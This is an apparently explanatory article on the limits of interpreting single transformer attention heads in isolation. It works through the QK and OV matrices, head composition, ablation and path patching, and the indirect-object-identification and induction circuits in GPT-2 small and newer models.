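# The Limits of Analyzing Single Attention Heads in Isolation

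## How an attention head works and how heads are connected

Almost all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token computes a score for every token that might come next. Most of its parts work on one token at a time. The exceptions are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model can repeat a name from three sentences back. A small model has about a hundred heads, and a large one has thousands.

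Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer such networks, often describe a model head by head, saying for example that one head copies names and another attends to the previous word. This assumes that the function belongs to the head, so that someone could in principle find it in the head's own weights. The assumption is partly true, and the equation for a single head shows which part. Most researchers now use the form of that equation from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic.

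### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is weak by present standards, but researchers have studied its heads closely and its dimensions are convenient for examples. It has 12 layers of 12 heads each. A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps and updates at each token position.

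Each layer adds to the residual stream twice, first through its attention heads and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Layers only add to the stream, so its value at any depth is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities.

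In this literature, a component "reads" from the residual stream when it multiplies the stream's vector by one of its weight matrices, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its result back. The stream itself does no processing. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. A layer can write in some directions of the 768-dimensional space, and a much later layer can read those same directions, while the layers between them leave the information unchanged.

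### One head, step by step

Let $x_j$ be the residual vector at position $j$ when it reaches a given layer. A head in that layer has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, each shrink a vector from 768 numbers to 64, the head dimension $d_h$. The fourth, $W_O$, expands 64 numbers back to 768.

To compute its output at position $i$, the head first forms a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ from the current position, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ from the current position and each earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$, gives a score $s_{ij}$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

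$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})}$$

These weights are the attention pattern. The sum stops at $i$ because the model may not look ahead at tokens it has yet to predict. Next the head computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ for each position, adds the values together in proportion to the weights, and multiplies the result by $W_O$. Everything after the softmax is linear, so $W_O$ and $W_V$ merge into one matrix:

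$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

According to the head equation, if a head puts a weight of 0.9 on the token "Mary" and 0.1 on the first token of the text, its output is $0.9\,W_{OV}x_{\text{Mary}} + 0.1\,W_{OV}x_{\text{first}}$.

The same merging works for the scores. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$,

$$q_i^\top k_j = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

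So a head amounts to two matrices. The QK matrix determines how strongly one position attends to another, and the OV matrix (for "output-value") determines what the head writes when it attends there. The four original matrices affect the head's behavior only through these products. For example, multiplying $W_V$ by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse would leave that behavior unchanged. The merged form is used only for analysis, since running a model with it would be very slow.

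Both products are 768-by-768 matrices, but each passes its input through only 64 numbers. Their rank, the number of independent directions they can handle, is therefore at most 64. This means a head's OV matrix ignores at least 704 of the 768 dimensions at the positions the head attends to. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) concludes that a head can read from and write to only a small subspace of the residual stream. Two heads can easily use subspaces that barely overlap, and then neither has much effect on the other.

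The equation also separates where a head attends from what it moves. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, each head is a linear function of its inputs, which makes it relatively easy to study.

### Why one head looks like a unit

Textbook descriptions of the transformer do not present heads as separate. They stack the results $r^1, r^2, \dots$ of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. But that matrix splits into blocks, one for each head:

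$$\left[ W_O^1 \;\; W_O^2 \;\; \cdots \right] \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \cdots$$

The two procedures give the same result. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, without taking each other's outputs as input, and the layer adds their outputs together.

The final residual vector is a sum and $W_U$ is linear, so the logits are also a sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write this sum with one term for the embedding, one for each MLP and one for each head. A head's term, $W_U h(x)$, is its direct effect, which is the part of its influence on the logits that passes through no later component. An analyst can calculate how much any one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads added to the logit of "Mary" in a given sentence. However, before each layer and again before the unembedding,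 the model rescales the residual vector to a standard size (layer normalization), and the scale depends on the whole vector. The sum is exact only if one treats that scale as a constant.

Studying heads one at a time has limits because only $W_{OV}$ in the head equation belongs to the head. The vectors $x_j$ come from earlier parts of the model. In the tenth layer of GPT-2 small, for example, the vector at "Mary" contains the embedding of "Mary" plus whatever 108 earlier heads and nine MLPs have written there, so $W_{OV}$ alone does not determine what information the head takes from that position. The attention pattern also depends on the vectors at the current position and every earlier one, because the softmax divides a fixed total weight among all of them. The effect of the head's output vector on the prediction depends on the unembedding and on all the later heads and MLPs whose weights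 respond to that vector's direction.

When the earlier component is a head, the dependence is called composition, and it takes three forms, depending on which of the later head's matrices reads the earlier head's output. In Q-composition, the output enters the later head's queries and changes what they match. In K-composition, it enters the keys and changes which positions match the queries. In V-composition, it enters the values and changes what information the later head moves. Q- and K-composition affect the attention pattern through the softmax. V-composition leaves the pattern unchanged and multiplies the two heads' OV matrices, giving $W_{OV}^{\text{later}} W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}$, so the pair works much like one head.

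Elhage and colleagues developed this algebra on toy models with no MLPs and at most two layers. In an ordinary model, the MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters, and because they are nonlinear, one cannot multiply through them in the same way. The equation for a head still holds, but it is much harder to trace where the head's inputs come from and which later components use its output.

### Ablation and path patching

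Weights alone therefore leave much open, so researchers also experiment on the running model. In the most common experiment, ablation, they replace a component's output with something uninformative, let the rest of the model run, and see how the prediction changes. The result can depend on the replacement. Zero ablation inserts a vector of zeros. This is simple, but later components may depend on the head's average output as a kind of constant, and zeros can push the model into a state that no real text produces. Mean ablation inserts the head's average output over a set of texts, which removes only the information that varies within that set. Resample ablation inserts the head's output from one other text.

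Ablating a head affects every later component, so the experiment measures the head's total effect, both direct and indirect. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to isolate one connection. The method uses an original text and a variant that lacks the information of interest. The researcher records a head's output on the variant, then reruns the original and substitutes the recorded output in only one place, such as the input a chosen later head uses to form its queries. Every other component still receives the head's original output. This is possible because the residual stream is a sum, so the researcher can replace a single term in one component's input. Any change in the logits must then have come through that connection.

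When the logits are the receiver, path patching measures a head's direct effect. Wang and colleagues count a path as direct if it avoids other attention heads, even if it runs through MLPs, so this effect can include computation in the MLPs. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) uses the same definition.

### A running example: indirect object identification

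Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Choosing the name that has appeared only once solves the task.

The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time across 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates. The average difference was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other.

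Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits and found a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out the task. It has 26 heads in seven classes. The table lists their roles for the example sentence.

| Class | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Effect of its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | first "John" | records at "went" that "John" came just before |
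| Duplicate token heads | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | second "John" | steers the name mover heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
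| Backup name mover heads | final "to" | varies from head to head | does the name movers' job if an experimenter ablates them |

The circuit contains all three kinds of composition. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Here that token is "went", and the induction heads can locate it only because a previous token head has written "John" into the keys there (K-composition). The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and read the signal that duplicate token and induction heads have written at that position (V-composition). They write it at the final "to", where it enters the queries of the name mover heads (Q-composition). When the researchers patched that last connection, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

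The head that produces the answer copies names, so "name mover" is a reasonable label for it. But earlier heads, which have almost no direct effect on the output, determine the choice of "Mary" over "John".

To test this account, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit's heads and found that 87% of the logit difference remained. They took the averages from sentences with three different names, because averages over the IOI sentences themselves would have preserved the information that a name repeats, which is half of what the model needs to answer correctly. They also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model works by detecting repeated names, adding a sentence that mentions Mary again should cause errors. With that sentence added, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. With an extra mention of John instead, the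 error rate was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

A larger gap is that the study left the MLPs in place throughout. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer does little harm, but ablating all of them together leaves the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads are the part of the mechanism that moves information, and they rely on MLPs whose contribution the study did not examine.

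### What newer models change

In GPT-2 small, every head has its own four matrices, and the model adds position information once, at the embedding. Most newer models differ in both respects.

The first change is grouped-query attention, which Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed in *GQA*. A model that generates text has to load the keys and values of all previous tokens for each new token, which is a major bottleneck. To reduce this loading, grouped-query attention divides the heads into groups. The heads in each group share one set of keys and one set of values, but each head keeps its own queries. On a large T5-family model with eight groups, this cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score over seven summarization, translation and question-answering datasets fell only from 47.2 to 47.1. Grouped-query attention and its close relatives are now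 the norm, appearing in 96 of the 138 models counted in the online LLM Architecture Gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*.

For a head $h$ in group $g$, the matrices become

$$W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^g, \qquad W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^g$$

Heads in a group can attend to different positions and write in different directions, but their values all read the same subspace, because the shared matrix $W_V^g$ discards everything outside it. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model meant to run on personal devices, in which each layer has 32 query heads but only two sets of keys and values. The head dimension is 128 and the residual stream has 6,656 dimensions. Through their values, all 32 heads together can read at most 256 of those dimensions, compared with up to 4,096 if each head had its own value matrix.

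Sharing weights within a group affects what counts as a single head. If two heads in a group read the same features, that is partly because they share weights. Nobody can edit those shared weights for one head alone. *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that changing a group's key weights alters the attention pattern of every head in the group, and that the effect differs between heads because each has its own queries. Sharing weights doesn't make it harder to ablate one head's output.

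The second change is rotary position encoding, from Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*. Rather than add a position vector to the embedding, the model treats each query and key as a list of number pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly, by one radian per token, and others very slowly, by about one ten-thousandth of a radian in the standard setting. In the dot product the two rotations partly cancel, and only the distance between the tokens remains:

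$$q_i^\top k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top R^{\,j-i}\, W_K\, x_j$$

Here $R^{\,j-i}$ is the rotation for a distance of $j-i$. The head therefore has a separate QK matrix for each distance, and the plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is exact only when a token attends to itself. The values are not rotated, so the OV matrix is unaffected.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that rotation need not make scores shrink as tokens get further apart, contrary to what Su and colleagues had argued. They proved that for any query and any chosen distance there is a key whose score peaks at that distance, and that with random queries and keys the average score is zero at every distance. In Google's Gemma 7B, they found that a few heads use the fastest pairs to attend to the previous token, whatever it is. But most of the weight in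 queries and keys is in the slowest pairs, which the researchers suspect carry meaning. Those pairs rotate very little across a hundred tokens, so the plain QK matrix should be a fair approximation at short range for a head that depends on them, but it would be badly misleading for a previous-token head.

Designs continue to vary. Muse Glimmer 30B applies the rotation only in the three out of four layers whose heads attend to no more than the last 2,048 tokens, so the heads in its remaining layers have a single QK matrix again. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model with about 7 billion parameters, describes rotating only a third of each head's dimensions. Both models also use gated attention, ZGCM-1 in 27 of its 32 layers and Muse Glimmer 30B in all of its layers. ZGCM-1 computes its gate from the hidden state, alongside the queries, keys and values, and applies it to the attention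 output. A gated head's final output therefore depends on the gate as well as on the attention pattern and the OV matrix, so the head equation needs one more factor.

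## What a head's value-output matrix shows on its own

A head's attention pattern changes with each text, but its value-output (OV) matrix is fixed after training, so anyone with the weights can study it without running the model. The case for treating a head as a unit is strongest here. If a head's function can be described in terms of words, such as copying a name or turning a country into its capital, it is often visible in this matrix alone, and researchers have checked many such interpretations against the running model.

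### From weights to a table of tokens

In GPT-2 small, the OV matrix is a 768-by-768 grid of numbers whose rows and columns have no meaning of their own. Elhage and colleagues make it readable by multiplying it by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other:

$$T = W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_E$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, with one column for each token. The table $T$ has a row and a column for every token. The entry in column "France" and row "Paris" is the amount the head adds to the logit of "Paris" when it puts all its attention on "France". This assumes that the vector at "France" contains only that token's embedding, and it ignores layer normalization. With about 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries.

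In a model with one layer and no MLPs, no earlier component has changed the embeddings, so the table is essentially exact. Together with a similar table for the QK matrix, it describes the head as a list of rules: if token A came earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely. The rules can also show the model's mistakes. Suppose one head helps the model write both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". From both "in" and "at", it attends to "keep" and raises the logits of "mind" and "bay". What it writes depends only on "keep", so it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in their one-layer models.

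"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares this to understanding a giant linear regression, where nothing is hidden but there is far too much to keep in mind. In practice, researchers either summarize the table or test it for a particular pattern.

### Testing for copying

The simplest pattern is copying, where a head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues test for it with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of $T$ is a weighted combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in the combination raise one another's logits. These tokens might all be plural words, or all be spellings of one word. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is probably a copying head. Dividing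 the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values gives a score, which is 1 if all are positive and −1 if all are negative.

The calculation takes little compute even though the table is large, because the nonzero eigenvalues of $T = W_U W_O W_V W_E$ are the same as those of $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which is only 64 by 64. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, and reading through the tables gave the same impression.

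Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying, but they don't prove it. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

A head's value-output matrix can have eigenvalues of 1 and 2 even though attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, which give each token's effect on its own logit, so positive eigenvalues show only that the head copies on average. It is also unclear what should count as copying. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words without copying the words themselves.

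Wang and colleagues used a more direct test on the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. They took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, converted the result to logits, and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. Across 1,000 samples, each of the three name movers passed more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, the negative name movers passed 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. The test simulates perfect attention to the name, so the results don't depend on the head's actual attention pattern.

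The first MLP does play a part, and that matters for anyone who wants to read a head from its own weights. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, and later heads seem to get a token's identity mainly from what the first MLP writes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, call this output the token's effective embedding. When McDougall and colleagues deleted the original embedding from the stream just after the first MLP, the model's predictions got very slightly better. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 3.047 to 3.044 on 3,000 documents. For GPT-2 small, then, the useful table is

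$$T' = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

where $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP. One can still compute this table without any text, but it describes the head together with another component.

### Matching heads to known relations

Copying is one relation between an input token and an output token, and the same table can reveal others. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested for 20 of them, including country to capital, word to antonym, verb to past tense and English to Spanish. They examined every head in six models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1 70B. For each relation $R$ they collected a set $D_R$ of word pairs, such as (France, Paris), and gave each head the score

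$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[\,t \text{ is among the } k \text{ tokens the head promotes most for } s\,\big]$$

This is the share of pairs for which the table has the right answer among its top $k$ entries. For most relations, $k$ was 10, or 25 in the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. Elhelo and Geva also passed the embeddings through the first MLP, except in Llama-3.1 70B. To find heads that suppress a relation, they reversed the sign of the table.

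They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. Because this threshold is low, they checked how often random matrices with the same average and spread as the real ones reached it. In five of the models, none did. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

They then tested whether the scores predict what heads do in a running model. They gave the model short prompts such as "This is a document about England", recorded each head's output at the word being tested, and scored that output in the same way. When they forced each head to attend only to the word itself, the two scores agreed well. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals. It was much lower for a few relations, such as 0.44 for matching an occupation to a workplace.

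The other test was ablation. In Pythia 12B, an open model from 2023, zeroing the 75 heads with the highest scores for capitals reduced accuracy on capital questions from 97% to zero. Zeroing 75 random heads left it at 95%, and accuracy on unrelated tasks stayed at about 90%. The evidence is weaker for the largest model, Llama-3.1 70B. Removing 133 heads reduced accuracy on questions about a country's language only from 96% to 90%, and removing 154 noun-to-pronoun heads made no difference. Even where the effect is large, zeroing 75 heads at once supports the labels only as a group, because many of them could be wrong without changing the result.

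A list of 20 relations can't reveal functions that aren't on it, so Elhelo and Geva added an open-ended procedure. For each head, they found the 30 tokens whose vectors the OV matrix enlarges most relative to their original length, listed the five tokens that each one promotes, and asked the language model GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The share was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers, and between 20% and 60% in the early and last layers. One head in Pythia 6.9B, for example, maps "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade".

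The 62% figure is probably too high. Five graduate students checked 272 of the heads and agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, or about 17% of the heads checked, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see. The share of heads with a visible pattern may therefore be closer to half, which is still a large share for a method that never runs the model being studied.

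### What rank does and does not limit

All of these tables have rank at most 64 because they pass through the head's 64 dimensions. In GPT-2 small, $W_V$ and $W_O$ contain 49,152 numbers each, or 98,304 together. A 768-by-768 matrix without a rank limit would have 589,824.

With its attention pattern fixed, a head can carry at most 64 independent quantities from one position to another, so it can't copy a whole residual vector or set 50,000 logits independently. When it raises the logit of "Paris", it will usually change the logits of many other tokens too.

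But we can infer little from the limit about how many tokens or concepts a head can handle. Even a table of rank 2 could make every token in the vocabulary promote itself more than any other token. If each token is a different point on a circle and each logit is the dot product of two tokens' points, every token's largest logit is for itself. The margins would be tiny in two dimensions but can be comfortable in 64, because two random unit vectors in a 64-dimensional space typically have a dot product of only about an eighth. A head can therefore treat thousands of tokens differently, though with some interference between them.

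Low rank also doesn't prevent heads from using overlapping directions. The 12 heads in a layer have 768 dimensions in total, enough to cover the whole residual stream. The model's 144 heads have 9,216, or 12 times the width of the stream, so many heads must read and write overlapping directions. On average, a random direction has one twelfth of its squared length inside the subspace that a given head reads. A head will therefore pick up a small part of most signals in the stream, unless training has arranged the directions to prevent it.

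To see what a head does with its 64 dimensions, one can split the OV matrix into singular vectors:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each term reads one direction, $v_k$, and writes one direction, $u_k$, with a strength $\sigma_k$, its singular value. The read directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the write directions. Multiplying $u_k$ by the unembedding gives a list of the tokens the term promotes. If the list contains "fire", "flame" and "burning", the term is easy to interpret. Millidge and Black proposed interpreting weights this way in 2022, and used a language model to help label the lists. Elhelo and Geva object that such a list doesn't show which inputs lead to which outputs, and a head's function depends on that mapping.

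Reversing the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so an analyst has to look at the tokens at both ends of the list. If two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can mix their vectors, so only the plane they span is well defined.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) tested whether singular directions matter when the model runs. They split the QK, OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into singular directions and trained a mask value for each one, aiming to preserve the model's predictions on a task with as few directions as possible. For the OV and MLP matrices, lowering a direction's mask value replaced its input with the input from an altered prompt. On the IOI task, about 9% of the directions were enough to match the full model's output 77% of the time, with accuracy falling from 79% to 70%. Choosing the directions with the largest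 singular values worked considerably worse. In head 9.6, a name mover, the top direction responds mainly to the first token of the text, whatever the task.

So a large singular value isn't a reliable guide to which directions a task uses. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) reports that the smallest singular values of transformer weight matrices, as well as the largest, differ markedly from those of random matrices, a sign that training shaped them. An analyst who reads only the first few singular vectors may therefore miss part of what the head learned. Ahmad and colleagues tested only GPT-2 small, and on a number-prediction task their reduced model matched the original only 33% of the time.

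### Copy suppression in head 10.7

McDougall and colleagues tried to explain what one head does across ordinary web text, whereas most accounts of single heads rest on one task or on lists of words. They chose head 10.7 in GPT-2 small (head 7 in layer 10, both counted from zero). It is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name in IOI sentences even though the model was trained to predict the next word.

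McDougall and colleagues argue that this behavior is one case of a more general function, which they call copy suppression. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. Head 10.7 then attends to the earlier appearance, and its output lowers that token's logit. For instance, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favor "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

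They first studied the head's behavior by mean-ablating it on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and sampling from the 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect. These predictions account for half of the head's total benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, a token from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They found the model's predictions at that stage with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model.

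In the head's OV table, built from effective embeddings, 84.7% of tokens are among the ten most suppressed in the whole vocabulary when the head attends to them. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". The pattern also holds on real text, where an earlier token that received more than 10% of the head's attention was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time. The suppression is not specific to names, although it appeared to be in the earlier study because that study used sentences about names.

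McDougall and colleagues used the QK matrix to score predicted tokens against earlier ones. On the query side, they represented each token by its unembedding vector, the direction the residual stream moves in when the model predicts that token. On the key side, they used effective embeddings. For 95.7% of tokens, the highest score went to the same token on the other side. The match was much weaker with effective embeddings on both sides, so the head does more than attend to repeats of the current word.

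The last step was to strip the head down to this mechanism and measure how much of its effect survived. For each token the head attends to, they kept only the part of its output that directly lowers that token's logit. They also replaced the contributions of most earlier tokens with averages, keeping just the 5% of tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They compared the resulting predictions with the original ones using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

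$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{ablated}}$ is the divergence after mean-ablating the head's direct effect, and both divergences are averages over the text. The stripped head kept 76.9% of the effect. Restricting only the output kept 81.1%, and restricting only the attended tokens kept 95.2%. The 81.1% is striking because restricting the output leaves the head a single direction to write in for each token it attends to.

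This is a strong result for a single head, though the number depends a good deal on the metric. McDougall and colleagues also report that the stripped head kept 82% of the average change in loss, but only 45% when they ignored the sign of each change. A score of 50% would not mean much, because many other heads in the last three layers kept more than half of their effect under at least one of the two restrictions.

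The account of what the head writes is also better supported than the account of where it attends. The 76.9% figure uses the head's real attention weights for the tokens that were kept. When the researchers recomputed the attention using only the unembedding directions in the residual stream, they recovered 25% of the effect. Adding related words (such as plurals and capitalized forms) and fitting two extra numbers for each token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. Some other part of the query also affects the head's attention, but the researchers could not tell what it represents.

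Even this account of one head depends on the rest of the model. The OV matrix alone shows that the head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, but a head that penalized earlier words at random could have the same matrix. This head suppresses copying in particular because its queries contain the prediction that earlier layers have built up. If those layers stop predicting a repeated word, the head has much less to suppress, which is why it also contributes to self-repair when someone ablates the copying heads. McDougall and colleagues say they have not explained exactly when the head suppresses a token, or how strongly.

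### What the matrix leaves out

The OV table has an entry for every possible input, including inputs that the head never attends to. It therefore shows what the head would write if it attended to a token, but not how often it does. The table below gives some idea of how much this matters. It compares how well Elhelo and Geva's scores predict a head's output when they force the head to attend to the word in question and when they let it attend normally.

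| Relation | Llama-3.1 8B, forced | Llama-3.1 8B, normal | Pythia 12B, forced | Pythia 12B, normal | GPT-2 xl, forced | GPT-2 xl, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying names | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Copying any word | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

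The correlations stay high for capitals in all three models but fall sharply for copying in two of them. The prompts were also very short, so a head had few other words to attend to. The scores may well be less reliable in longer texts.

Some functions can't be written as a table of tokens. Elhelo and Geva give idioms and information about position as examples, and they suggest that heads in early layers may compute things that only later layers use. For instance, the duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit produce a signal that steers other heads' attention. An analyst would learn very little from converting that signal into logits for "Paris" or "Mary".

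The vector at a position can also contain much more than information about its own token. Elhelo and Geva found that their scores carried over well to words made of several tokens, whose meaning the model has to assemble from more than one position, so the readings can still hold when a vector contains some mixed information. They are least certain where earlier layers have added information that no single word expresses.

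A head's value-output matrix can show that the head is able to copy names, even if it rarely does so in a given task. In GPT-2 small, Elhelo and Geva's method identified all three name movers from their weights, along with 21 other heads that copy names. Six of the 21 were among the backup heads that Wang and colleagues had described, and the other 15 were not. When the researchers forced these heads to attend to a name, the scores from the weights had a correlation of 0.94 with what the heads wrote. The heads can therefore copy names, but they evidently do little copying in IOI sentences.

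For one of them, head 8.11, the table gives the right name for 88% of the names tested. When the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head's actual output gave the right name for only 23%. When the prompt listed names and their copies, it gave the right name for 92%. The OV matrix was the same for both prompts, and the difference came from how much attention the head gave to the name.

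## How earlier layers determine where a head attends

A head can copy a name only if it attends to that name, and the head's own weights are often not enough to explain where it attends.

The attention pattern starts from scores. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, position $i$ gives position $j$ the score $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$. In the first layer, $x_i$ and $x_j$ are just embeddings, so the weights and the visible text determine every score. In later layers, each vector is an embedding $e$ plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have written at that position, $w$. The score then has four parts:

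$$s_{ij} = e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + w_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\, w_j + w_i^\top W_{QK}\, w_j$$

Someone with only the head's QK matrix and the text can calculate $e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j$, but none of the terms that contain $w$. In the best-understood circuits, those terms determine where the head attends.

### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues found the simplest example, which requires two heads, in a two-layer model without MLPs. In a text of the form A B … A, such as "teal lamp and teal", an induction head attends from the second A back to B and raises B's logit, thus predicting "lamp".

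The embedding of "lamp" does not indicate that "teal" came before it, so the direct score $e_{\text{teal}}^\top W_{QK}\, e_{\text{lamp}}$ is the same in "teal lamp and teal" as in "lamp and teal", where attending to "lamp" would not help. A previous-token head in the first layer supplies this information. At each position, it attends to the token before and writes a transformed copy of that token's embedding. Let $P$ be its OV matrix, and suppose the text opens with a start marker. The table shows what enters the second layer. It also shows, with the second "teal" as the query, the part of each score that depends on what the previous-token head wrote into the key.

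| Position | Token | Residual vector | Key-side term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | teal | $e_{\text{teal}} + P e_{\text{start}}$ | $e_{\text{teal}}^\top W_{QK} P\, e_{\text{start}}$ |
| 2 | lamp | $e_{\text{lamp}} + P e_{\text{teal}}$ | $e_{\text{teal}}^\top W_{QK} P\, e_{\text{teal}}$ |
| 3 | and | $e_{\text{and}} + P e_{\text{lamp}}$ | $e_{\text{teal}}^\top W_{QK} P\, e_{\text{lamp}}$ |
| 4 | teal | $e_{\text{teal}} + P e_{\text{and}}$ | $e_{\text{teal}}^\top W_{QK} P\, e_{\text{and}}$ |

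The query token "teal" matches the key only at "lamp", and only because the previous-token head wrote "teal" to that position. If the product $W_{QK} P$ gives high scores to identical tokens and low scores to different ones, the head attends to "lamp", and its OV matrix copies from that position. This is called K-composition, and the matrix that determines the match combines weights from both heads.

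Elhage and colleagues checked this with the same eigenvalue test they use for copying. For every induction head in the model, the matching matrix $W_E^\top W_{QK} P\, W_E$ and the OV table both had strongly positive eigenvalues. The theory predicts the positive sign, and selecting the heads partly for their large K-composition didn't guarantee it, because a large product can also have negative eigenvalues. The heads also behaved as expected on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics can't help.

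An analyst who studied the previous-token head alone would misjudge it too, because its main use is to label positions for a later layer. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect the induction heads' keys at "went", the word after the first "John". They found two, 4.11 and 2.2, which also attend to the previous token in random text more consistently than any other heads.

### How S-inhibition heads steer the name movers

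In the IOI circuit, the name movers' queries determine which name they attend to. These heads attend from the final "to" back to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. The keys at the first "Mary" and the first "John" can't show which name will repeat, because a token's vector depends only on the text up to that point. The information that "John" repeats therefore has to reach the name movers through the query at "to".

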